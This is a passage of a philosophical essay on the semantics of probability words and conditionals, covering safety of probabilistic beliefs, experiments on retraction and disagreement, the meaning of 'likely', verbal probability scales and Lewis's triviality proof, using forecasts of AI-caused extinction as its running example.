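A justified and true belief can still fall short of knowledge if it is true by luck. Beddor and Goldstein, in *Mighty Knowledge*, discuss Moss's example of such a belief about probability. Alice takes part in a psychology study that is supposed to tell her how likely it is that she finds her friend Bert attractive. Disgruntled assistants have sent nearly every participant a fake letter saying that they probably do find their friend attractive. Alice happens to get a genuine letter, which correctly says the same. She believes it but doesn't seem to know it. A forecaster who happened to read the one honest safety report among many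 fabricated ones would be in the same position.

To exclude such cases, many philosophers require that knowledge be safe, meaning that the person could not easily have been wrong. There must be no nearby possible world in which she has the belief and it is false. But probabilistic contents classify probability measures rather than worlds, so it isn't obvious what it means for one to be false in a world. As MacFarlane explains, Moss counts "It is 50 percent likely that the coin landed heads" as true in a world if that world is 50 percent likely to be one where the coin landed heads. The sceptic can then point to a nearby world where it landed tails. That world is 0 percent likely to be one where it landed heads, so Dev's belief is false there and therefore unsafe.

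Moss answers that it depends on how we describe the world. Dev's belief is false if we describe it as the world most like ours in which the coin landed tails. But if we describe it as the world most like ours in which he tossed the coin slightly harder, it is 50 percent likely to be a world where the coin landed heads, and his belief is true. Similarly, it can be true that ticket 23433 probably lost and false that the winning ticket probably lost, even if they are the same ticket.

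MacFarlane thinks this concedes too much. Someone who has bought a lottery ticket can know that he has probably lost even while he vividly imagines winning. MacFarlane suggests that Moss give up on safety for probabilistic contents and look for another way to exclude luck. Beddor and Goldstein try to save safety instead. In their theory, every possible world determines a body of information, and a belief is safe if, in every nearby world where the person holds it, it is true relative to that world's information. Suppose Ana believes that extinction is at least 10 percent likely because she read it in a headline, and would have believed it even if researchers had already found a reliable way to control AI. Her belief is unsafe if they could easily have found one and the information in such a world makes extinction less than 10 percent likely.

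### Calling the other figure false

Since Moss rejects relative truth, anyone who accepts Ana's content must call Ben's false. Accepting Ana's content means having a credence of 0.2 in extinction, which lies outside Ben's set, and on a deflationary view of truth, rejecting what Ben said is the same as calling it false. Ben must call Ana's content false for the same reason, and someone with a credence of 5 percent must call both false. Everyone can therefore agree that at least one of the two is wrong. A relativist agrees, but can add that each figure is true from the position of the person who gave it. Moss can't add this, so Ana can grant Ben at most that his evidence justifies his 1 percent.

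But Ana relies only on her own credences when she calls Ben's figure false, so the theory gives her no independent way to find out which of them is mistaken. Survivors in 2101 would have to call both figures false, as they would on the relativist's view. On Moss's view, they would also have to say that nobody in 2026 knew that extinction was at least 10 percent likely, however good the evidence for it was.

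## What experiments show about retraction and overheard claims

Arguments about "might" and "probably" often depend on what ordinary speakers would say, and philosophers report opposite intuitions about the same examples. Since 2014, several researchers have presented such examples to members of the public. In most of these examples, a speaker with good evidence says that something might be true, it turns out to be false, and participants judge what she said.

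Suppose Sally says "Joe might be in Boston" and Joe is in fact in Berkeley. In their simplest forms, the theories predict different answers to three questions:

| Theory | Is Sally's statement false? | Should she take it back? | Does an eavesdropper who knows where Joe is contradict her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualism, with the speaker's own information | No | No | No |
| Contextualism, with the information of everyone in the conversation | Only if someone in the conversation knew better | Only if someone in the conversation knew better | No |
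| Relativism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expressivism | Neither true nor false, so no clear prediction | Yes, if taking it back means withdrawing a proposal | They disagree in attitude, but not about a proposition |

### True, but worth taking back

Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin ran the four experiments in *Epistemic modals and context* (2014) on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. In their main story, a mobster called Fat Tony fakes his death by planting evidence at the docks. The next evening, two experts discuss the evidence on television. Expert A says "Fat Tony is dead", and Expert B says "Fat Tony might be dead".

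Each of 130 participants rated one of four claims on a scale from 1 ("completely disagree") to 7 ("completely agree"). The claims were that what Expert A said is true, that what Expert A said is false, and the same two claims about Expert B. Although participants knew that Tony was alive, they agreed more that B's statement was true than that it was false. They agreed more that A's statement was false.

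Relativists usually put an eavesdropper in the story, so Knobe and Yalcin also tried a version in which Tony watches the programme from his safehouse. He tells his henchmen that the expert's statement is either true or false, and 123 participants rated their agreement with him. Their answers were somewhat closer to what relativism predicts, but they still agreed with Tony more when he called the statement true than when he called it false.

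Participants were more willing to accept the retraction of a "might" claim than to call the claim false. In a longer version of the story, both experts learn that Tony is alive and say "I was wrong." The 82 participants agreed that A was right to say this, but their ratings for B were in the middle of the scale. Knobe and Yalcin then used MacFarlane's Boston example with 159 people. Sally says that Joe might be in Boston, and George then gets an email from Joe, who is in Berkeley. One group rated whether what Sally said is false, and another rated whether it would be appropriate for her to take it back, for example by saying "Ok, scratch that". The second group strongly agreed that taking it back would be appropriate, but the first group did not strongly agree that what she said was false. In a version where Sally says that Joe is in Boston, without "might", the two ratings did not differ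 significantly.

In *Eavesdropping* (2020), Phillips and Mandelkern repeated the Boston experiment as part of a study with 242 participants and found the same gap. Participants' average rating of whether Sally's "might" statement was false fell near the midpoint of the scale.

People also take back other kinds of speech without meaning that what they said was false, as when a customer orders a coffee and then says "scratch that". Knobe and Yalcin suggest that a speaker who retracts is mainly undoing the effect of her words on the conversation. By saying that Joe might be in Boston, Sally got George to treat Boston as an open possibility. After the email, neither of them wants to treat it that way, and she can withdraw the suggestion while still thinking it was true when she made it.

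This weakens any argument that what Sally said was false because she was willing to retract it. It does not refute MacFarlane's Retraction Rule, which requires speakers to retract what is untrue from their present position but also allows them to retract for other reasons. The experiment didn't test the rule directly either, because participants judged whether retraction would be appropriate, not whether it was required. The wording may also matter. Participants were lukewarm about "I was wrong", with which a speaker admits a mistake, as she does not with "Ok, scratch that". But the two experiments used different stories as well as different words, so we can't tell how much of the difference in responses is due to the wording.

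A relativist could reply that the everyday word "false" need not match the technical notion of truth in a semantic theory. Knobe and Yalcin accept that the two may be indirectly related. But a relativist who makes this reply can no longer use the fact that people call overheard claims false as evidence for relativism.

### Saying "No" without calling it false

People can also say "No" to a statement that they don't consider false. In an example from Khoo's *Modal disagreements* (2015), someone says that the bank is open today, and a friend replies, "No, the bank might be open today", because it could be a national holiday. The friend doesn't believe that the bank is closed, so "No" is a sensible reply but "That's false, the bank might be open today" is not. Similarly, if Jim ate all the cookies, we can answer "Jim ate some of the cookies" with "No, he ate all of them", even though he did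 eat some.

Khoo tested whether people treat "might" statements in this way. Each of 60 participants read a story in which Beth says that Jim is at home when he is actually at the office, and then a version of the Fat Tony story in which an expert called Smith says that Tony might be dead. One group rated whether the statements were false. The other rated whether they would reply with something like "No, Jim is actually working in his office right now" or "No, Fat Tony is alive. He faked his death." The mean ratings, again from 1 to 7, were:

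| Statement | Agreed that it was false | Would reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
| "Jim is at home right now" | 6.10 | 5.60 |
| "Fat Tony might be dead" | 2.42 | 5.03 |

The sample was small, and some participants may have chosen the reply about Fat Tony to give Smith the important news that Tony was alive, without caring much about the "No". Still, the gap between 2.42 and 5.03 is large, and there was no comparable gap for the statement about Jim.

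In Khoo's explanation, someone who says that Tony might be dead is usually proposing that the group not take it for granted that he is alive. A listener who knows he is alive has good reason to reject that proposal, whether or not she thinks the statement is false. All three theories can accommodate this:

- A contextualist can say that Smith is talking about the best evidence available to the group. The listener agrees that this evidence leaves Tony's death open, but she has evidence of her own and wants the others to know that he is alive.
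- An expressivist can say that the listener is refusing to share Smith's state of mind. To explain the low ratings for "false", Yalcin suggests that people answer an easier question instead, such as whether someone with Smith's evidence would be right to accept what he said.
- A relativist can say that participants judged the statement by Smith's information, as the flexible version of MacFarlane's theory allows.

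According to *Modal Disagreements*, a page of online notes on Khoo's experiment, Rudin's (2025) theory of assertion also predicts the gap, because in that theory a claim's truth depends on the speaker's information and its rejection depends on the listener's.

The argument against contextualism assumed that Ben's "No" contradicts what Ana said. If people often say "No" to statements they don't consider false, as Khoo's result suggests, his "No" is weaker evidence of a contradiction. It is still evidence that he is rejecting her figure. MacFarlane points out that if someone says it is unlikely that Joe is in Boston, we can't naturally reply, "That's wrong. I just saw him down the hall." We could if "That's wrong" referred only to Joe's being in Boston.

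### Asking whether both can be right

Truth and retraction concern one speaker at a time. Katz and Salerno (2015), in *Epistemic Modal Disagreement*, asked directly about pairs of speakers, one of whom says that something might be so and the other that it can't be. Participants said whether both claims could be true at the same time, which is close to MacFarlane's preclusion of joint accuracy. In the first study, 265 people each judged one of four stories:

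| Story | Said that both claims can be true |
|---|---|
| Two people watch a man approach, and only one is close enough to see that he isn't Fred | 62 percent |
| Sally and George discuss whether Joe is in Boston | 37 percent |
| Sally worries that she has missed her bus, and George, who knows she hasn't, overhears | 74 percent |
| An FBI agent who knows where Joe is listens to Sally through a hidden device | About 50 percent |

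Relativism predicts low figures in every row. Contextualism fits the results better if the relevant information is what the people in the conversation have, because it then predicts a low figure only for Sally and George's discussion. It also predicts a high figure for the FBI agent, but participants were evenly split on that case.

To find out whether the eavesdropping or the subject made the difference, Katz and Salerno then combined four relations between the speakers with four settings. The speakers were in the same conversation, in unrelated conversations, or in a conversation that someone overheard from nearby or from far away. They talked about a performer in a coffee shop, a maths test, a bus, or, in an academic journal, the origins of the Mesoamericans. Each of the four questionnaires had 120 to 150 usable participants.

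The relation between the speakers hardly mattered. The share of participants who said the two claims could not both be true was 52 percent for a shared conversation, 47 percent for unrelated conversations, 46 percent for a nearby eavesdropper and 51 percent for a distant one. The setting mattered more, with the share rising from 39 percent in the coffee shop to 60 percent in the academic journal. Neither contextualism nor relativism explains this effect. Katz and Salerno suspect that participants drew on what they know about the world, for example that academics tend to disagree with one another in print.

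These judgements also seem unstable. In the first study, only 26 percent of participants found a conflict when George overheard Sally at the bus stop, but 55 percent found one in the second study's version, which also had a nearby eavesdropper at a bus stop. People may simply find it hard to judge whether two claims conflict. About a quarter of the second study's participants, counted before those who failed the screening questions were excluded, missed an obvious conflict between two claims about the price of a flight.

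Khoo and Phillips, in work they first described in 2017, used a different question, asking participants to rate whether at least one of two inspectors' claims must be false. Phillips and Mandelkern repeated the experiment with 405 people. Inspector A examines the docks and says Fat Tony could have died there. Inspector B has seen security footage proving that he didn't, and says he couldn't have. In another version, both inspectors hear the Chief of Police say on television that Tony could have died at the docks, and A calls this true while B calls it false.

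The mean agreement that one claim must be false was 4.62 out of 7 for "could" and "couldn't", with no significant difference between the two versions. It was 5.69 when the inspectors made or judged flat statements about whether Tony died at the docks, and 3.42 when one inspector said "I have served on the police force for twenty years" and the other said that he had not.

These results are awkward for both contextualism and relativism. If contextualism were right and "could" statements were simply about the speaker's own evidence, people should have found the inspectors' claims as compatible as the inspectors' claims about their own careers. The Chief's statement would also have a single truth value, so the two inspectors who judged it should have seemed to conflict much more clearly than they did. If relativism were right, people should have found as much conflict with "could" statements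 as with flat ones.

An average can also hide opposite answers. The standard deviation for the "could" statements was 2.06, which is large on a seven-point scale. Skovgaard-Olsen's *Norm Conflict and Epistemic Modals* re-examined the findings of Knobe and Yalcin and of Khoo and Phillips and found that individuals varied substantially. A further experiment, with several sessions, classified participants by the semantic theory that fitted their answers. If people interpret "might" differently, an average rating is a poor guide to what any of them means by the word.

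### "Probably" and "I think"

Beddor and Egan (2018) tested "probably" in a case where nobody knows the outcome. John sees his doctor because he is worried about strep throat. An initial test indicates a 75 percent chance that he doesn't have it, and the doctor tells him, "You probably don't have strep throat." Two days later another test indicates a 90 percent chance that he does. John tells a new doctor what the first one said and asks whether it is true. Participants chose which answer would be correct, "Yes, it is" or "No, it's not."

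In one version, John wants to know whether he needs antibiotics. In the other, he wants to know whether he can rely on his first doctor, and the new doctor has confirmed that the first made no mistakes with the initial test. In the original experiment, 27 percent of participants chose "Yes" in the antibiotics version and 61 percent did in the doctor version. Phillips and Mandelkern analysed 473 responses in their replication and found a bigger difference, with 83 percent choosing "No" in the antibiotics version and 29 percent in the doctor version.

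Beddor and Egan take this as support for a flexible relativism, on which truth depends on the assessor's information and on the question the assessor is trying to answer. But John's practical purpose may have influenced participants in a simpler way. A patient deciding about antibiotics needs to hear that he probably has strep, and "No, it's not" tells him so at once. Participants could have chosen that answer because it was more helpful, without having any view about whether the first doctor's sentence was true.

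Phillips and Mandelkern then changed the first doctor's words to "I don't think you have strep throat." The results were similar, with 75 percent choosing "No" in the antibiotics version and 27 percent in the other. As with "might", people were also more willing to let Sally take back "I think Joe is in Boston" than to call it false. But the truth of "I think" statements is unlikely to depend on the assessor's information, because Joe's email can't change what Sally thought before it arrived, and a throat culture can't change what a doctor thought two days earlier. Phillips and Mandelkern conclude that the same general habits of judging truth and disagreement probably explain the answers about "might", "probably" and "I think", and that such answers can't show whether contextualism, relativism or expressivism is correct.

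Their argument would be stronger if "I think" always reported a state of mind. But participants may have taken the doctor to be making a cautious claim about John's throat, in which case "probably" and "I think" would get similar answers because both are hedges. An explicit credence report, such as "My credence that you have strep is 25 percent," would be a better comparison. If participants also called that false after the second test, they could hardly be judging it by its literal meaning.

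### From Fat Tony to Ana and Ben

Most of these stories differ from Ana and Ben's dispute in two ways. Participants know that Fat Tony is alive or that Joe is in Berkeley, but nobody knows whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Ana and Ben also agree that AI might do so, so they aren't disputing a "might" claim.

The strep story is closer to Ana and Ben's case, because both doctors have only probabilities. But the doctors' probabilities are on opposite sides of 50 percent, while Ana and Ben would both say that AI probably won't cause extinction. An experiment about "probably" could therefore miss their disagreement. The percentages in the strep story come from the tests, and the sentence that participants judged contains no number. None of the experiments described here asked people to judge a statement such as "There is a 20 percent chance".

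The new doctor has all the first doctor's evidence plus a further test. Judging the earlier statement by the later evidence is reasonable if the aim is to decide on treatment. Ben doesn't have this advantage over Ana. He may have the same evidence and weigh it differently, so the fact that participants side with the better-informed doctor gives us no reason to expect them to side with Ben.

The effect of John's purpose may apply more easily to AI forecasts. Asked whether Ana's figure is true, someone deciding how much to spend on AI safety might look at the latest evidence, while someone deciding whether to trust her next forecast might look at the evidence she had when she gave the figure. If so, two readers could give opposite answers without disagreeing about AI or about Ana.

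A more direct test would describe two forecasters, Ana and Ben, who have read the same reports. Ana says there is a 20 percent chance of extinction, and Ben says 1 percent. Different groups of participants would judge whether both statements can be true, whether at least one forecaster has made a mistake, and whether Ana should take back her original figure if she later lowers it to 5 percent. Some participants would read "My credence is 20 percent" instead of "There is a 20 percent chance", and others would compare 20 percent with 21. If people found as much conflict between two credence reports as between two bare probability statements, the conflict they notice between Ana and Ben would be poor evidence that their sentences contradict each other.

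## Likely, probably and 20 percent

Ana and Ben agree that AI probably won't cause human extinction by 2100, although the probabilities they give for it differ by a factor of 20. How much a listener learns from a word like "likely" depends on how probable something must be to count as likely. Linguists have studied this by comparing "likely" with adjectives such as "tall" and "full".

### Scales and thresholds

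Gradable adjectives, such as "tall", describe properties that things can have to a greater or lesser degree. In the usual analysis, a gradable adjective maps each thing to a degree on a scale, which is an ordered set of degrees. "Tom is taller than Sam" compares two heights. "Tom is tall" is true if his height reaches a threshold, which is much higher for basketball players than for ten-year-olds. "Tom is 1.2 metres tall" states his height and leaves open whether he is tall.

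Not every threshold shifts like this. In *Positive and Conditional Semantics for Gradable Modals*, Klecha defends Chris Kennedy's theory that whether a threshold shifts depends on the shape of the scale. The scale for "full" has a top, so a full cup is completely full. A nail counts as bent if it is not totally straight. Height has no maximum, so the context supplies the threshold for "tall".

If the scale for "likely" is probability, "20 percent likely" gives a degree on it, just as "1.2 metres tall" gives a height. The clauses for the other two uses are:

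- "S is more likely than T" is true if and only if P(S) > P(T).
- "S is likely" is true if and only if P(S) is above a threshold t.

These clauses don't specify whose probabilities P represents, so contextualists, relativists and expressivists can all use them. "Probably" works like "likely", except that we can't combine it with a number and say "20 percent probably".

The linguist Daniel Lassiter puts "possible", "likely" and "certain" on a single scale of probability. In his account, something is possible if its probability is above 0, likely if it reaches a threshold set by context, and certain if it is 1. Klecha objects that "certain" behaves differently. If Paul's victory couldn't be less likely, his defeat couldn't be more likely. But if Obama's victory couldn't be less certain, his defeat couldn't be less certain either. Klecha suggests that "certain" measures someone's confidence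 in the evidence for a claim. If so, ordinary English already separates likelihood from certainty, much as Lohn wants analysts of AI risk to do.

In a search of a text corpus, Klecha found 44 examples of "percent certain", all with figures between 90 and 100 except one, which was 80. Ana can say that there is a 20 percent chance of extinction, but "I am 20 percent certain that AI will cause extinction" sounds odd, and a listener might think she is commenting on how little she knows.

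### Where "likely" begins

The simplest proposal puts the threshold at one half, as in Yalcin's clause for "probably". "Likely" then means "more likely than not". This explains why it sounds contradictory to call both rain and no rain likely, since their probabilities add up to 1 and cannot both exceed one half.

A basketball example suggests that the threshold can be lower. Cariani, Santorio and Wellwood, in *Confidence Reports*, imagine that the Warriors have a 49 percent chance of winning the NBA title and that no other team has more than 3 percent. In a discussion of which teams have the best shot, "It is likely that the Warriors will win" seems true, although it is slightly more probable that they will not. In their account, a claim is likely if it ranks above whatever people in the conversation are contrasting it with. When they are contrasting the claim with its being false, the threshold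 is one half. When they are comparing the Warriors with each of the other teams in turn, 49 percent is enough for a Warriors win to count as likely.

If whether rain counts as "likely" depends on which alternatives it is compared with, the word doesn't guarantee better-than-even odds. Suppose Cora gives human survival a probability of 40 percent and each of three separate routes to catastrophe 20 percent. She could call survival likely by comparing it with one route at a time, but most listeners would feel misled, because they would naturally compare surviving with not surviving. The choice of comparison matters less for Ana and Ben, because they are discussing only whether extinction will happen and both give it a probability far below one half.

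Being confident of something seems to require a higher probability than thinking it likely. Cariani and colleagues suggest that someone who learns there is a 51 percent chance of rain might think rain likely without being confident of it. The stakes may also affect whether someone counts as confident. In one example, Oleg is a week from retirement and is considering betting all his savings on something with an 80 percent chance of happening. He thinks it likely that he would win, but it sounds wrong to say he is confident of winning.

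### Ranking possibilities without numbers

Kratzer doubted that the meaning of "likely" involves numbers at all. Her account ranks possible worlds by how closely they match the normal course of events, and derives comparisons of likelihood from that ranking:

S is at least as likely as T if and only if, for every world where T is true, some world where S is true ranks at least as high.

The rule is attractive because people talked about what was likely long before anyone developed a mathematical theory of probability. But Yalcin and Lassiter showed that it gives wrong results for "or". Marushak illustrates the problem with a coin toss in *Probability Modals and Infinite Domains*. Heads is at least as likely as itself and at least as likely as tails. Kratzer's rule then implies that heads is at least as likely as "heads or tails", even though "heads or tails" is certain and heads is not.

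The same thing happens with Cora's forecast. One world represents survival, and three others represent the routes to catastrophe. Survival has a probability of 40 percent and each route has 20 percent, so the survival world ranks highest and the other three tie below it. The rule lets us match the survival world with all three catastrophe worlds, so each catastrophe world has a survival world ranked at least as high. Survival therefore comes out more likely than catastrophe, even though the three routes have a combined probability of 60 percent.

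Kratzer proposed a different rule in 2012, but Lassiter pointed out that it fails in the same way when the options do not overlap, as with survival and catastrophe. *Modality, Scale Structure, and Scalar Reasoning* (2014) compares likelihood to weight. One suitcase can be heavier than each of three others and still lighter than the three together. Kratzer's rule instead treats likelihood like temperature, which does not add in this way. Pouring three cups of warm tea into one pot does not make the tea hotter than the hottest cup.

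Holliday and Icard (2013), in *Measure semantics and qualitative semantics for epistemic modals*, repair the rule without using numbers. They require that each world in which T is true be matched with a different world in which S is true, ranked at least as high. The survival world can now be matched with only one of the three catastrophe worlds, which leaves two over. The rules give these results for Cora's forecast:

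| Claim | By the probabilities | Kratzer's original rule | Holliday and Icard's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival is likelier than any one route | True | True | True |
| Survival is likelier than catastrophe | False | True | False |
| Catastrophe is likelier than survival | True | False | False |

The repaired rule no longer supports the wrong conclusion, but it doesn't support the right one either. Holliday and Icard think it shouldn't, because a ranking of single worlds contains too little information to settle whether catastrophe is more likely than survival. If survival had a probability of 70 percent and each of the three routes to catastrophe 10 percent, the four worlds would be in the same order, but survival would be more likely than catastrophe.

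We can get the right answer by dividing survival into two worlds, each as likely as any one of the three routes to catastrophe. Pairing each survival world with a catastrophe world leaves one catastrophe world unpaired, so catastrophe is likelier. But dividing the possibilities into five equally likely cases in effect gives each a probability of one fifth.

Marushak objects that one-to-one matching fails when there are infinitely many possibilities. Suppose we know that the number of stars is finite but know no upper limit, and we rank every number equally. Each number can be matched with its double, so by this method the number is at least as likely to be even as it is to be either even or odd, which is certain. Yet an odd number is just as likely as an even one. Holliday and Icard exclude rankings of this kind, and Marushak argues that they have no good reason to, since a theory based on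 probability can handle the case. His objection applies only to matching worlds, not to theories that rank propositions directly, which Holliday and Icard also discuss.

The most important rule for a direct ranking is that outcomes common to both sides of a comparison make no difference. For example, "Brazil or Qatar will win the World Cup" is at least as likely as "the United States or Qatar will win the World Cup" if and only if Brazil is at least as likely to win as the United States. Participants in a preliminary online study by Holliday and Icard unanimously accepted equivalences like this. With a few simple conditions on the ranking, this rule is enough to avoid the mistakes about "or" without using numbers.

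Such rankings still allow some combinations that no assignment of probabilities could fit. The smallest involve five possibilities. Holliday and Icard's example is someone who holds all four of these opinions about the World Cup:

1. Argentina or England is likelier to win than China or Denmark.
2. Brazil or China is likelier to win than Argentina or Denmark.
3. Denmark is likelier to win than Argentina or China.
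4. Argentina, China or Denmark is likelier to win than Brazil or England.

On the "likelier" sides of the four opinions, Argentina, China and Denmark each appear twice, and Brazil and England once. The other sides contain the same teams the same number of times, so the probabilities on the two sides must add up to the same total. But the four opinions together require the total for the "likelier" sides to be larger. Hardly anyone would notice this just from hearing the opinions. Holliday and Icard conclude that intuitions about which statements follow from which cannot show that "more likely than" involves numerical probabilities, though they leave open that other linguistic evidence might.

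Intuitions are also unreliable in simpler cases. Chung and Mascarenhas, in *Modality, expected utility, and hypothesis testing*, discuss an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about Linda, a philosophy graduate who was active in student politics. About 85 percent of participants judged it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When Tversky and Kahneman ruled out reading "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", about 65 percent still made the error.

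One explanation that Chung and Mascarenhas favour is that people judge how well each description fits what they know about Linda, rather than how probable it is. A detailed story about how AI escapes control and kills everyone might also seem more probable to readers than extinction from AI in general. That would be a fact about how people reason, and it would not show that the meaning of "more likely" allows a particular route to extinction to be more probable than extinction itself.

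### What a number adds

Lassiter's other argument for numbers comes from phrases that need arithmetic, such as "twice as likely" and "95 percent certain". Cariani and colleagues respond with a compromise in which a plain "likely" needs only a ranking, while words such as "more" or "35 percent" require numerical measures.

Whatever the right theory of "likely" is, a ranking of only survival and extinction cannot distinguish Ana from Ben, because both rank survival as more likely. Their rankings differ only when they include other events, such as drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 10 of which are red. Ana thinks extinction is more likely than drawing a red ball, and Ben thinks it is less likely. By varying the number of red balls, Dev could find the number at which each of them considers the two events equally likely, which would be 20 for Ana and 1 for Ben. A single figure therefore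 summarizes a long list of such comparisons.

Adding a percentage to "likely" also removes the threshold. Something can be 20 percent likely without being likely, just as a child can be 1.2 metres tall without being tall. Klecha thinks that "20 percent" works here as a number of units, like "1.2 metres", and not like "half" in "half full". This would explain why we do not say that rain is "half likely". Some English speakers find even "50 percent likely" slightly odd, and Klecha's corpus search found only two examples of "percent likely" among 8,402 uses of "likely".

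"A 20 percent chance" is a more natural phrase than "20 percent likely", but "chance" and "likely" also differ in meaning. If the number is dropped, Ana and Ben would both agree that there is a chance of extinction and both deny that extinction is likely. Because "chance" can also refer to a physical feature of a situation, a reader could take "There is a 20 percent chance" to be about how dangerous AI is, and "It is 20 percent likely" to be about what the evidence supports. In everyday use, though, people switch between the two phrases without intending a different meaning.

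"20 percent" can also mean either exactly 20 percent or at least 20 percent. A company that promises to stop training its models when the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent breaks that promise if it continues at 30 percent, so its promise uses the "at least" reading. Ana and Ben cannot both mean "at least", because Ana's claim would then entail Ben's.

Forecasters usually round their figures. A forecaster who says 20 percent may be equally happy with 18 or 23, but saying 20.4 percent implies a method precise enough to justify the decimal. Rounding matters proportionally more for small figures. If Ana says 20 percent and rounds to the nearest 5 percentage points, her credence is between 17.5 and 22.5 percent, and the top of that range is less than a third higher than the bottom. If Ben says 1 percent and rounds to the nearest whole percentage point, his credence is between 0.5 and 1.5 percent,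 and the top is three times the bottom. Ben may also say 1 percent because it is the smallest figure people ordinarily mention. His credence could then be 0.1 percent, making Ana's 20 percent 200 times as high.

### How people read the words

In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had led the work, later asked his colleagues what probability they had in mind when they agreed on the phrase. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent proposed giving each phrase a fixed numerical range, such as 63 to 87 percent for "probable".

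Readers disagree about what expressions of probability mean as much as authors do. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) describes an experiment with 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. The officers read sentences that differed only in the expression of probability, and said what percentage they would understand each one to mean. They broadly agreed about "better than even", but their answers for the other expressions varied widely, and many fell outside Kent's ranges.

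Official bodies have since adopted scales like Kent's, but printing a scale doesn't ensure that readers follow it. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested sentences from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) on people in 24 countries. Participants typically read the probability words as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC defines them. Their readings were closer to the IPCC's definitions when the sentence included the numerical range next to the word.

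Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) found that people interpreted the same expression as a higher probability when it described a more severe outcome. If this applies to extinction, readers may take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability in a forecast of extinction than in a forecast of light rain.

The official scales also differ from one another, as Ana's and Ben's figures show:

| Scale | Ana's 20 percent | Ben's 1 percent |
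|---|---|---|
| Kent's proposal (1964) | "Probably not" (20 to 40 percent) | Below "almost certainly not" (2 to 12 percent) |
| IPCC | "Unlikely" (0 to 33 percent) | "Exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1 percent), but also "unlikely" |
| US intelligence agencies | On the border between "very unlikely" (5 to 20 percent) and "unlikely" (20 to 45 percent) | "Almost no chance" (1 to 5 percent) |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, so Ana and Ben could both write "unlikely" under its rules, even though she thinks extinction is 20 times as probable as he does. The American scale would make them choose different words, but it would still allow two analysts to write "very unlikely" when one meant 6 percent and the other 19.

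People who agree on a probability can also describe it in words that suggest they disagree. Suppose Cora and Dev both have a credence of 20 percent in extinction by 2100. Cora says that there is a real chance of it, and Dev says that it is unlikely. Both descriptions fit a probability of 20 percent, but Cora's draws attention to the possibility that extinction happens and Dev's to the possibility that it does not. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found that people were much readier to recommend a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would help than when it was "quite uncertain" that it would, although they took the two phrases to mean similar probabilities. An audience could therefore draw opposite conclusions from Cora's and Dev's remarks about whether to worry, and suppose that the two of them disagree.

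## Conditional statements of risk

Many forecasts of AI risk contain an "if". Ana might say, "If someone builds advanced AI, catastrophe is 40 percent likely." Some have no number, such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who warn about AI. To work out the overall probability of catastrophe from either sentence, a reader also needs to know how likely anyone is to build the technology and what the "if" means.

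Ana's earlier figures will serve as an example. Let A be the proposition that someone builds advanced AI, here superintelligence, by 2100, and C the proposition that AI causes a catastrophe, here human extinction, by then. For Ana, P(A) is 0.5, P(C|A) is 0.4 and, since she thinks C cannot happen without A, P(C) is 0.2. Her possible futures fall into three groups:

| Future | Ana's probability |
|---|---|
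| Someone builds advanced AI, and it causes a catastrophe | 0.2 |
| Someone builds advanced AI, and there is no catastrophe | 0.3 |
| Nobody builds advanced AI | 0.5 |

The sentence with the number fits these figures, because 0.2 is 40 percent of 0.5. The book's title is harder to match to them. Ana is unsure of it but doesn't dismiss it. If Ben asked her how likely it is that everyone dies if anyone builds advanced AI, she would naturally answer 40 percent.

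### Adams' thesis

The philosopher Ernest Adams based his theory of conditionals on answers like Ana's. According to Adams' thesis, "If A, then C" is acceptable to the degree that C is probable given A, written P(C|A). The thesis draws on Frank Ramsey's idea that we judge a conditional by supposing the first part and then judging the second. To judge the title, Ana sets aside the futures in which nobody builds advanced AI and asks how likely catastrophe is in the rest.

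The thesis fits ordinary judgements well. *Probability for epistemic modalities* (Goldstein and Santorio, 2021) gives an example in which Maria may have tossed a fair die. People judge "If Maria tossed the die, it landed on 1 or 2" to be one third likely, however likely they think it is that she tossed it. *Probabilities of conditionals* (Ciardelli and Ommundsen) reports that experiments on how people judge conditionals also mostly support the thesis.

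It does not cover sentences such as "If anyone had built it, everyone would have died." People in 2101 might say this about a technology that governments had banned in time, knowing that no catastrophe had occurred and imagining a different history.

A stronger claim than Adams' thesis is that 0.4 is the probability that the conditional is true. Philosophers often call this Stalnaker's thesis, after Robert Stalnaker, who held it briefly around 1970. It is stronger because it requires the conditional to express a proposition, one that is true in a set of possible futures to which Ana gives a total weight of 0.4.

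The most obvious reading of "If A, then C", as the material conditional of elementary logic, makes it far too probable. The material conditional is false only when A is true and C is false. It is therefore true in the catastrophic futures and in all those where nobody builds advanced AI, which gives it a probability of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. By the same method, "If someone builds advanced AI, there will be no catastrophe" gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so Ana would have to consider both it and its opposite probable. A permanent ban on advanced AI would make both of them true. Multiplying the 0.7 by the 0.5 probability of A would also give a risk of catastrophe of 0.35 instead of 0.2.

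No other combination of the three groups adds up to 0.4. The conditional would have to be true in the catastrophic futures, which have a weight of 0.2, and in two fifths of the futures where nobody builds advanced AI, which would add the other 0.2. Perhaps those are the futures in which advanced AI would have been dangerous if someone had built it. David Lewis's 1976 proof rules out this solution too.

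### Lewis's triviality proof

Lewis's proof has four premises:

- Fixed proposition: "If A, then C" expresses a proposition, which stays the same when a person's evidence changes. Call it A→C.
- Stalnaker's thesis: P(A→C) = P(C|A) for every rational person who gives A a probability above 0.
- Total probability: the probability of any proposition is the average of its probability given C and its probability given not-C, weighted by the probabilities of C and not-C.
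- Conditionalisation: a rational person who learns something adopts the probabilities she previously had conditional on it, and is still rational afterwards.

With Ana's figures, the proof goes as follows:

1. P(A→C) = P(C|A) = 0.4, by Stalnaker's thesis.
2. P(A→C) = P(A→C|C) × P(C) + P(A→C|not-C) × P(not-C), by total probability.
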